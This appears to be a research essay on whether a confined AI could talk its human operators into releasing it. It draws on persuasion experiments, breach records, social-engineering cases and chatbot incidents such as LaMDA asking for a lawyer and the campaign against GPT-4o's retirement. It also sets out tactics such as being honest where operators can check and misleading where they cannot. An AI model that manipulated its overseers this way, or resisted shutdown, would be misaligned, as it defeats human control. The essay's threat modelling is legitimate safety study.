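The 2025 experiments suggest that making an AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate, so an AI that supplies more facts may not leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using an AI with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81 percent were accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it became more persuasive, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. With the same change, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

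Training an AI to persuade had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. With two openly available models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The combination of methods they judged most persuasive made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made fewer than 6, and 16 percent were inaccurate.

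Lying does not seem to make an AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." An AI that has to keep producing claims probably runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones.

However, falsehoods did not seem to hurt the AI's standing with volunteers. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked volunteers whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). Volunteers were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

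An operator therefore couldn't reliably detect manipulation by looking for false statements in an AI's explanation. False statements may be ordinary mistakes, and the AI could steer him using only true ones, much as the chatbots that sold books did.

### Tone and stamina

An AI can also adjust its tone, and it never gets tired. There is little evidence that either advantage helps it persuade people, and an experiment with quiz questions suggests that people may tire of the AI.

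For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for. The study measured answers instead of opinions, so it could test whether persuasion misled people.

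People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Their scores rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78 and 62 percent. Arguing for the wrong answer therefore lowered scores by about 15 percentage points when Claude did it and about 8 when people did.

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording and found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and that quiz takers complied more often with persuaders who used them. But when Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) checked this, their AIs used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports another set of experiments with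 quiz-like questions, found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. None of these researchers varied tone on its own, so confident or flattering language may accompany persuasion without causing it.

In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders showed no sign of fatigue and did as well in later conversations as in earlier ones. Claude, however, became less persuasive over the course of the quiz. Its success rate began about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders', but this lead shrank by about a point with each question, to about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had seen through one of those attempts, they went along with Claude 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. Seeing through a human persuader made no significant difference.

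Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount what the AI said and that its style became repetitive. An AI that keeps arguing with one suspicious operator may therefore become less persuasive. Its ability to keep arguing would be more useful if it could hold separate conversations with hundreds of operators who had not yet seen it fail.

### Comparisons in which AI gains little

A follow-up to the quiz experiment used DeepSeek v3. The model did not beat the human persuaders overall by more than chance could explain, though it did when arguing for wrong answers (35 percent against 28). This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

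In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans short messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive only when arguing for right-wing positions, such as support for deportations. On left-wing positions, it and the consultants did about equally well. All eight consultants were Democrats and may have been poor at arguing for views they opposed. Having GPT-4 write in the style of the reader's own party did not help significantly overall. The messages were fixed and dated from 2023, so the study is weak evidence of what a newer AI can do in conversation.

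*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies, some of which had found AI at least as persuasive as people and others less persuasive. Much of the variation depended on circumstances such as the subject. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven more recent models in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Earlier researchers had concluded that AI was no more persuasive than ordinary campaigning.

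The negative results show that AI does not always persuade better than people, but most of them involve older models, fixed messages or both. The debater experiments are the better guide to text conversation with the models of 2026. They tested 275 human persuaders (debaters, ordinary volunteers and the winners of a persuasion tournament), and no individual clearly beat the AI's average.

### Advice from an assistant with a bad record

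An operator who uses an AI day after day has a chance to learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and found that whether people learned this depended almost entirely on whether anyone told them the right answers.

The first three experiments used psychology students. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, but told students only that their adviser might not always be correct. In the first four rounds, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched.

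In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every round. In the fifth round, 95 percent switched to the assistant's answer if it had been right in all four earlier rounds, and 61 percent did if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students never learned the right answers, and the assistant's record made no difference. 90 percent switched after it had been right four times, and 89 percent after it had been wrong four times. These rates are high partly because the students had little confidence on the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance in the first experiment.

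The third experiment removed that advantage. In the fifth round, the researchers gave each of 420 students the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The assistant had to talk them out of that answer. Some students had a conversation, and others got a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons. The table shows the percentage who switched to the wrong answer in that round.

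| What the student got | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67 | 21 |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38 | 48 |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25 | 6 |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19 | 16 |

The 38 and 48 percent are both success rates for bad advice in the last round. The labels "good" and "bad" describe the assistant's earlier record. The ten-point gap could well be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer an assistant that is always wrong. People could not tell that assistant from one that had always been right, and almost half of them gave up a correct answer because of it.

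Students who received no feedback could partly tell when the assistant was wrong. In the first four rounds, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. With one-line hints instead of conversation, students accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Conversation therefore helped students tell good arguments from bad, though it also made the bad ones more convincing. But resisting a wrong answer in one round did not make students warier of the assistant in the last, apparently because no one had confirmed that they were right to resist.

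The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. The people taking advice always learned the right answer afterwards. Across all rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, they ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. In the last round, the AI persuaded 90 percent of people if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, past accuracy made little difference (51 and 45 percent). Human advisers were much more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood (65 and 33 percent), while the AI's rates (78 and 63 percent) were not clearly different.

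### Operators who cannot check the answers

Some operators get the same kind of feedback as the students in the first experiment. A programmer who accepts an AI's correction to a program can run the program and see whether it works. But a supervisor who accepts an AI's opinion that a change to the monitoring system is harmless may never find out whether it was, because the change could remove the evidence that would show the opinion was wrong. People often consult an AI because they don't know the answer, and then they are like the students who heard nothing back.

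Feedback protected students from an assistant that was wrong from the start, but it made them more vulnerable to one that was right until the last question. Of those who had seen the assistant proved right four times, 67 percent let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had heard nothing about its record. A rough calculation suggests that the difference is too large to be due to chance. An AI with a hidden purpose would have good reason to answer honestly wherever the operator can check, and mislead him only where he can't.

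An AI may not need months of good answers to earn trust, though. Trust was high from the start, so the assistants could lose more of it than they could gain. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it in the first round, before it had any record. This rose to 90 percent after four right answers, but the increase could be chance. In a fairer comparison, in which the AI was right equally often both times, the rise was from 74 to 90 percent and probably real. A good record therefore seems to help an AI, but a new operator may trust it almost as much.

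An operator who catches an AI's error may also be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. In the first experiment, students who had seen the assistant proved wrong four times knew that it was unreliable. But they thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that it had been instructed to mislead them (5.9), which was the true explanation. An operator who treats an AI's wrong answers as mistakes will usually be right, but the same habit would lead him to overlook deliberate deception.

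### Volunteers, small stakes and acts

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer or a student earning course credit, and had agreed to have the conversation. This limitation matters less for operators, who have to read what the AI writes, than for voters, who can ignore it. But operators also know the system and often the subject. In the debater experiments, the AI's lead over people was slightly smaller among volunteers who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

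The stakes in these experiments were low. Most measured opinions, and a volunteer who moves from 40 to 53 on a scale gives up nothing. The quiz takers lost a little money. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested one other act, giving to charity. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the volunteers got another bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

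Giving away part of an unexpected pound is still very different from breaking a rule at work. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on behaviour, and fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. The style that changes opinions most may therefore not be the best for getting an operator to act.

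The fading of the effect is less reassuring when a decision soon follows the conversation. A voter who hears an argument in January has plenty of time to return to their earlier view before an election in November, but an operator needs to be persuaded only for as long as it takes to approve a request, and some approvals are hard to undo. Most of the experiments also measured the effect of a single conversation, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the AI repeated its case every week.

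The probability that a gatekeeper gives way depends on how close he already was to doing so, so it can't be calculated from an average shift alone. Suppose an operator will approve a request once his confidence that it is safe passes 50 on a 100-point scale. A 13-point shift would lead him to approve if he started at 45, but not if he started at 5. Someone with firm orders to refuse presumably starts near the bottom, and none of these volunteers had such orders. A supervisor who is free to approve a plausible request may well start near the middle.

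## How often barriers fail through people

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, help-desk workers and prison staff have orders to refuse. Records of break-ins show how often intruders get past people like them. Researchers need such records to test whether people underestimate manipulation, by comparing what happens with what people expect. The intruders in these records were human, and most were criminals after money, so the figures are only a starting point for judging an AI.

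### Tricked employees and software flaws

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents in which someone obtained data without permission. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, supplied the records, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The analysts excluded breaches caused by an employee's mistake or abuse of access, then looked for the intruders' first action in each of the roughly 20,000 that remained. The table gives the percentage that began in each way.

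| How the intruders got in | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20 | 31 |
| Phishing | 16 | 16 |
| Pretexting | about 6 | 6 |
| Abusing passwords and other credentials | 22 | 13 |

In phishing, the attacker sends a deceptive message and waits for somebody to act on it. In pretexting, the attacker invents a situation and talks the victim through it, often by telephone. In the latest report, 22 percent of breaches began with phishing or pretexting, and 31 percent began with software flaws. The two shares were about equal a year earlier. Only pretexting is a conversation in the ordinary sense, and about 6 percent of breaches began with it.

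These figures depend on how analysts file a breach that fits two rows. Suppose a caller persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in with the new one. The breach involves both deception and a misused password, and analysts file it under whichever came first. Pretexting had no row before the 2026 report, so analysts counted some of these breaches as credential abuse. As a result, the two figures in the 2025 column overlap. Without the new row, credential abuse would have been 16 percent in 2026 instead of 13.

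Analysts can also count everything that happened at any stage of a breach, so one breach may fall into several categories. Counting this way, Verizon found that 21 percent of breaches involved deceiving or pressuring a person, 32 percent involved an exploited flaw and 39 percent involved credential abuse.

Verizon reports that 62 percent of breaches involved a "human element". The category includes deception, plain mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong customer, and stolen passwords, which criminals can buy from one another without speaking to the owner. Readers can easily mistake the figure for the share of breaches in which an attacker tricked somebody. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 report, when the total was 60 percent. Credential abuse played a part in 32 percent of breaches, deception or pressure in 23 percent, errors in 14 percent and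 contact with malicious software in 7 percent. These add up to more than 60 percent, so some breaches count more than once.

Someone who has read that most breaches involve people may believe that tricking employees is the main way in. If they took the 62 percent as the share of breaches that involve such trickery, they would overestimate the conversational route almost threefold, whereas the claim about judgment is that people underestimate it. But Verizon did not ask anybody to guess these shares, so its records show how common each route is, not how common people think it is.

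### Attempts and successes

DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by Britain's technology and interior ministries, instead asked 2,112 businesses about the breaches and attacks they had noticed in the past year. Forty-three percent reported at least one. Of those, 88 percent reported phishing, 28 percent reported people impersonating the business or its staff, 16 percent malicious software, and 2 percent outsiders getting into files or networks. These percentages overlap too, because a business could report several kinds.

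The survey mostly measures attempts, while Verizon measures successes, so comparing the 88 with the 2 does not show that nearly all break-ins go through people. The survey counts a business as a victim of phishing if its staff received fraudulent emails, whether or not anyone believed them. One large firm told the researchers that it blocked more than 1,000 attempts a week, and it would count even if every one of them failed. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at zero.

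Together, the two sources suggest that deceptive messages are extremely common but that each one seldom works. Many companies test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and in the median test in Verizon's data, 1.4 percent of recipients clicked. The proposer who says he would refuse is probably right about any single email. But if each of 200 employees has an independent 1.4 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 94 percent. The chance of a breach is lower, because a click does not always let an intruder in.

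Verizon's percentages also depend on which methods attackers choose. Most criminals presumably take the easiest route, so the 22 percent reflects how often they try deception as well as how often it works. If companies patched their software faster, deception would make up a larger share of breaches even if people were no easier to fool.

### Whether AI has changed the balance

The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose by 11 percentage points in a year, while the share that began with deception hardly changed. There is little evidence so far that AI caused the rise, although it has made flaws easier to find and exploit. The records end in November 2025, and there are more ordinary explanations. Companies had fallen behind with repairs. They had completely fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already exploit, down from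 38 percent a year earlier, and the typical company had 16 of them to fix, up from 11. Verizon had also started to collect more records in bulk from well-known extortion and espionage campaigns. One flaw in a popular product can expose many victims in these campaigns, so part of the rise may come from the way Verizon gathered its data.

Criminals use AI for deception. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had taken action against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in methods they sought its AI's help with, and exploiting flaws made up 32 percent. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI helps less experienced groups write fluently in their victims' language, but that fluency alone may not fool more people. Most phishing is a single message, so this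 is weak evidence about the effect of a long conversation with a persuasive AI.

Shortly before publication, the analysts added that AI models had produced results in April 2026 that captured the attention of the leading experts on finding software flaws. The next report will probably show a further shift towards technical attacks. If it does, people who fear software flaws more than trickery will be right about human attackers.

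### Opening a barrier the way it was designed to open

A lock opens for anyone who has the key, whatever their reason for using it. When a warehouse guard lets in an intruder in overalls, the lock and the alarm both work properly, and the entry log shows an authorised person opening a door that he opens every day. A thicker door would not stop the intruder, and it would not have helped when employees handed a stranger their office keys.

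The same thing happens with computers. In a common attack described by Verizon, someone posing as technical support offers to fix a problem, and the employee gives them access to the machine. Defenders find this hard to detect because no malicious code runs at that point, and the intruder typically connects through software that the company has approved.

Alarms may still go off later, since an intruder has to do something once inside. At the British retailer Marks & Spencer, intruders got in on 17 April 2025 and the company noticed them two days later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of parliament that July that the intruders had impersonated a particular person, whose details they had, and that part of the entry involved another company (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). "They didn't just rock up and say, 'Would you change my password?'" he said. He had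 an obvious interest in making the deception sound sophisticated, and he gave few details because a police investigation was still under way.

Over the two or three years before the attack, Marks & Spencer had trebled its security staff to 80 and doubled its spending on security. Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance, much of it because the company shut down its own systems to contain the attack. He pointed out that 50,000 people worked on those systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. As with multiple operators, the chance that at least one person fails grows with the number of people, though any AI laboratory would have far fewer gatekeepers.

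A second case needed hardly any skill, if the victim's account is right. Clorox, the American cleaning-products company, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a caller repeatedly got workers to reset an employee's login details without proving who he was. It puts the damage at $380 million. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow service, which it performed reasonably, and blames Clorox's poor security.

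The workers had written instructions not to reset anything without checking the caller's identity, so by Clorox's account they were gatekeepers who broke a clear rule simply because someone asked. Clorox says recordings of the calls exist, so this part of the dispute should be easier to settle than most. But the workers' job is to be helpful and they reset passwords all day, so they had less reason to be suspicious than a gatekeeper whose only instruction is to keep an AI confined.

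### Cut steel and a willing employee

An escape can also require both a broken barrier and a person's help. On 6 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, through holes they had cut in the back walls of their cells. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran the prison's tailor shop, later admitted having affairs with both men and smuggling in hacksaw blades for them, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*. During a 23-day manhunt, police killed Matt, then shot and captured Sweat.

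A year after the escape, New York's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a report on it. The Associated Press summarised her findings as chronic complacency, complicit employees and failures of basic security. Officers had not searched the bags of employees coming to work and had counted prisoners carelessly at night. Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell working on the escape, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts* (2016). A guard had brought the blades in as a favour to Mitchell, without knowing what he was carrying.

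The escape required both manipulation and cutting, because the prisoners could not cut through steel without the blades, and Mitchell's help alone would not have got them through the wall. Proper searches might have found the blades, and a careful count on any of those 85 nights might have revealed an empty bed. An analyst who classified the escape by its first step would call it influence on a person, and one who classified it by the damaged barrier would call it a physical workaround, but either label alone would leave out part of what happened.

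Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that many news outlets concentrated on the spectacular break-out, while others noted that employees' misconduct was central. Someone who remembers only the hole in the wall may conclude that the prison needed thicker steel. The focus on the break-out is what we would expect if people find physical escapes easier to picture, though coverage of one escape is weak evidence.

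In some respects Matt and Sweat were more like a confined AI than the help-desk callers were. They could not pretend to be anyone else, because Mitchell knew they were prisoners. She also knew that the prison would never have allowed what they wanted, and they had time to build a relationship with her. She was an accomplice as well as a target, so some of their influence on her may be better described as persuasion than manipulation. But they met in person and the relationships were romantic, so it is hard to say how much they could have influenced her through writing alone.

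The case is also well known because the escape succeeded. Staff in many prisons talk to inmates every day without helping any of them escape, so the Clinton case shows that this can happen but not how often. However, the public broadcaster BTPM (2018) reported on a later inquiry that began with another improper relationship between an inmate and a civilian worker at Clinton in 2017. Surprise inspections at four state prisons then found officers asleep on duty and basement doors unlocked.

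### Whether organisations neglect the danger

DSIT and Home Office found that 81 percent of British businesses had up-to-date protection against malicious software, while 19 percent ran staff training or awareness activities. Comparing these figures is an unfair way to judge whether businesses neglect manipulation through conversation. Protective software often comes with the computer, while training takes up working time, and a business with three employees may see little need for a course. Among large businesses, 84 percent trained their staff.

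The businesses also showed concern about phishing. Of those that could specify an attack, 69 percent named phishing as the most disruptive kind. After an attack, 31 percent changed something about people or training, the most common kind of step to prevent another. These figures also count how many businesses take a measure, not how much they spend on it, so they can't show whether spending matches the risk.

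Verizon's data suggest that organisations test their staff with deceptive emails far more often than with deceptive conversations. The data include 8,395 campaigns that used imitation phishing emails, but only 35 that used telephone calls, text messages or similar channels. The median success rate was about 2 percent for those 35 campaigns, compared with 1.4 percent for email, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much. The imbalance in the number of campaigns partly reflects which testing companies share their data, though Verizon also had trouble finding companies that run tests by phone or text. This gives some support to the claim about judgment, although what an organisation tests is only an indirect sign of what its managers believe.

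### From human intruders to a text-only AI

These percentages don't apply directly to a text-only AI. Criminals can use a human voice and claim to be an employee who has lost a password, whereas an AI's operators usually know they are reading messages from an AI. Criminals can also choose among thousands of companies and move on when a help desk is careful, so records of successful breaches overrepresent careless organisations and people caught at a bad moment. A confined AI would have to persuade its own operators, who might be few and well prepared.

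The percentages for software flaws don't transfer to a text-only AI any better. It can write a program that attacks a server, but somebody else has to run it, so most of its technical options also depend on a person who reads its output. Conversation would therefore account for a much larger share of its possible escapes than the 22 percent Verizon found for human attackers. That share would be large even if the total chance of escape were tiny, so it does not show that the AI is dangerous.

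Human attackers also have to research their targets, whereas an AI in regular use learns about its users as it helps them. A large British travel company told the government's researchers that fraudsters had spent 12 months researching one person before a telephone fraud that nearly cost the company half a million pounds. An AI that had helped that person with their work every day for a year might know just as much about them.

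## What chatbots have led people to do

Changing someone's mind doesn't help a confined AI until that person acts on the new opinion. The volunteers who discussed British policy or gave away part of a bonus risked almost nothing by changing their minds. Outside the laboratory, people have lost a job, ended relationships and campaigned against a company after talking with chatbots, and some were trying to help the chatbot.

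### From reading to acting

A chatbot's text can lead a person to act in three steps. First, the person comes to trust the chatbot, perhaps because it has been useful or has seemed kind. Then they form a view of what it is, for example that it knows better than they do, or that it is someone whose interests deserve protection. Finally, they act on that view, perhaps by approving a request, publishing a statement, spending money, or arguing on the chatbot's behalf to people who can decide what happens to it.

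A tired supervisor can approve an AI's request without having any view of the AI. But a view of the AI can lead someone to do many things. Someone who thinks an AI is good with databases will approve its requests about databases, and someone who thinks it is a person in danger may look for ways to help it without being asked.

All three steps have been documented. Experiments have measured trust, including students' trust in an assistant that was always wrong. A Google engineer decided that a chatbot was a person, and some users of Anthropic's Claude have treated it as an authority over their lives. Chatbots have also led people to approve, publish and campaign. The evidence on paying is the thinnest, consisting mainly of small gifts in experiments and financial losses that researchers mention without details.

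These cases also differ in whether the system aimed at the result. A system aims at a result if it chooses its words because they produce that result, and would change them if they stopped working. A chatbot that merely produces agreeable text can affect a reader just as strongly. When a reader resists, however, a system that aims at release will try another approach, while a merely agreeable chatbot will follow the reader's lead.

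### The engineer who found a lawyer for LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021, Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, began talking with LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) reports that he was testing it for hate speech. His concerns grew when LaMDA started to discuss its rights and personhood. He transcribed nine conversations and submitted an argument that LaMDA was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that in one conversation the chatbot said it believed it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. Google replied that there was no evidence of sentience and plenty of evidence against it.

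Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*. In June 2022, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it in his absence, but no one responded. Google had fired him by the end of July, as Prater (2022) reports in *Google's AI chatbot*.

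It is less clear who wanted the lawyer. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports Lemoine's claim that LaMDA asked him to get an attorney. By his account, he invited one to his house, the attorney talked with LaMDA, and LaMDA "chose to retain his services". Lemoine says the attorney later backed off for fear of losing his licence. He also says Google sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denies.

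If Lemoine's account is right, an operator carried out a chatbot's request at some risk to his career. But a request for a lawyer is also a likely next line in a conversation about a person's rights, and a chatbot can produce it without planning to gain an ally. Lemoine's published transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), doesn't settle the matter. He explains that he and a collaborator joined several chat sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies, so readers don't always see the exact words LaMDA was answering. Nothing in these accounts shows that LaMDA aimed at the result, and the simpler explanation is that it was producing agreeable text.

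Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a computer program. He told the Washington Post that he would otherwise have taken it for a child who happened to know physics. His expertise kept him from mistaking it for a human, but he already believed that something could be a person without being human, so his decision was partly philosophical. The conversations could have persuaded him without bypassing his judgment.

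The case is mixed evidence about gatekeepers. An operator broke his employer's rules for an AI's sake after only talking with it. But he sought publicity and legal help for LaMDA, and these accounts do not suggest that he gave it wider access to computers. His colleagues' silence also shows that a persuaded operator may achieve little if he has to persuade everyone else.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

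The users who defended GPT-4o had more success, for a while. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

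Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the campaign's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. These percentages may not represent users in general, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people may exaggerate their grief in public. Many posters also objected to losing a choice they had paid for. Lai concludes that this loss of choice turned private grievances into collective protest, although the data show only an association.

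The campaign returned when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back the previous summer because some paying users needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users built their own versions of the model.

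OpenAI did retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT this time, though developers could still use the model through the company's API, according to its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) later sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by subject. About 15 percent described experiences with GPT-4o, and 11 percent (6,262 posts) concerned collective action.

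Lai attributes the campaign to people having grown fond of GPT-4o or built their work around it, and then losing it without warning. This could lead to a protest even if the model never asked anyone for help or tried to cause one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. The paper interprets the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. That seems too simple, since someone who has spent months fitting a tool into a business has a sensible reason to want it back.

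Whatever their reasons, the users helped delay the removal by six months by putting pressure on managers who may have had no attachment to GPT-4o themselves. A laboratory that checks only whether its own gatekeepers can resist an AI would miss this kind of influence. The episode also gives slight support to the claim that people underestimate manipulation through conversation. OpenAI had presented the change as an ordinary product update, and its quick reversal suggests that it had underestimated how strongly users would react.

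### Delusion and dependence

An elderly man from New Jersey packed his bags to meet "Big Sis Billie", a chatbot character, in New York City. He fell in the dark while hurrying for his train and died after three days in intensive care, according to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (September 2025). The article also mentions claims in two other cases that a chatbot persuaded someone to take their own life.

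The article covers the New Jersey case in only a few lines and doesn't reproduce the conversation. A chatbot could invite someone to visit simply by staying in character, so the account doesn't show that this one aimed to make him travel. We also can't infer from a single case how often such things happen.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for less extreme cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models screen, rate and summarise the conversations. They searched for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values. They then checked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

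The last column of the table applies each rate to 100 million conversations, a number the researchers use to illustrate a large chatbot's daily traffic.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations (percent) | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3 | about 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076 | 76,000 |
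| Signs that the user adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048 | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018 | 18,000 |

The researchers also looked for distorted beliefs in conversations with only moderate potential, so the third row is not a subset of the second. They found no signs that anyone had adopted moral judgments at odds with their own values, but users would rarely mention that in a chat.

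Users in the third row had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and some lost money. Most said they still believed these things rather than expressing regret, as one would expect if people seldom notice that a conversation has changed their minds. People who had sent messages drafted by Claude were more likely to regret it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

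Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. Most often, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so in emphatic terms such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the answer. Claude was agreeing with users rather than trying to delude them. This suggests that the danger depends on what the reader wants. An agreeable AI will presumably tell a gatekeeper that he is right to keep it confined if he asks, but it may tell him that the confinement is cruel or pointless if he already suspects so.

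Some users deferred to Claude's judgment. They called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions, though users more commonly treated it as an expert or mentor. Others consulted it before nearly everything they did, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Conversations with stronger signs of attachment or deference were also more likely to show that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted against their values. We would expect this if users' view of a chatbot affects whether they act on what it writes. But people in distress may both rely on a chatbot and make decisions they regret, so the association does not show that one caused the other.

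These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings, but that standard counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". When a problem appears in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, even occasional misreadings can inflate the total. But the researchers could not count anyone who acted on Claude's advice without mentioning it in the chat, so they think the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

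The figures also count conversations rather than people, and they are not rates of mental illness. No clinician examined the users, and some of them may have had the same delusions before they started chatting. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done the same things without the chatbot.

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgments or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The lower figure offers limited reassurance to an operator in a technical job, because the researchers were looking mainly for personal and moral influence, and their first filter removed purely technical exchanges. They could easily have missed a misleading explanation of a code change.

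### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

Chatbots write agreeable text partly because of how they are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to write replies that the second one rates highly. If the people can't tell a correct reply from a convincing but wrong one, the training rewards both.

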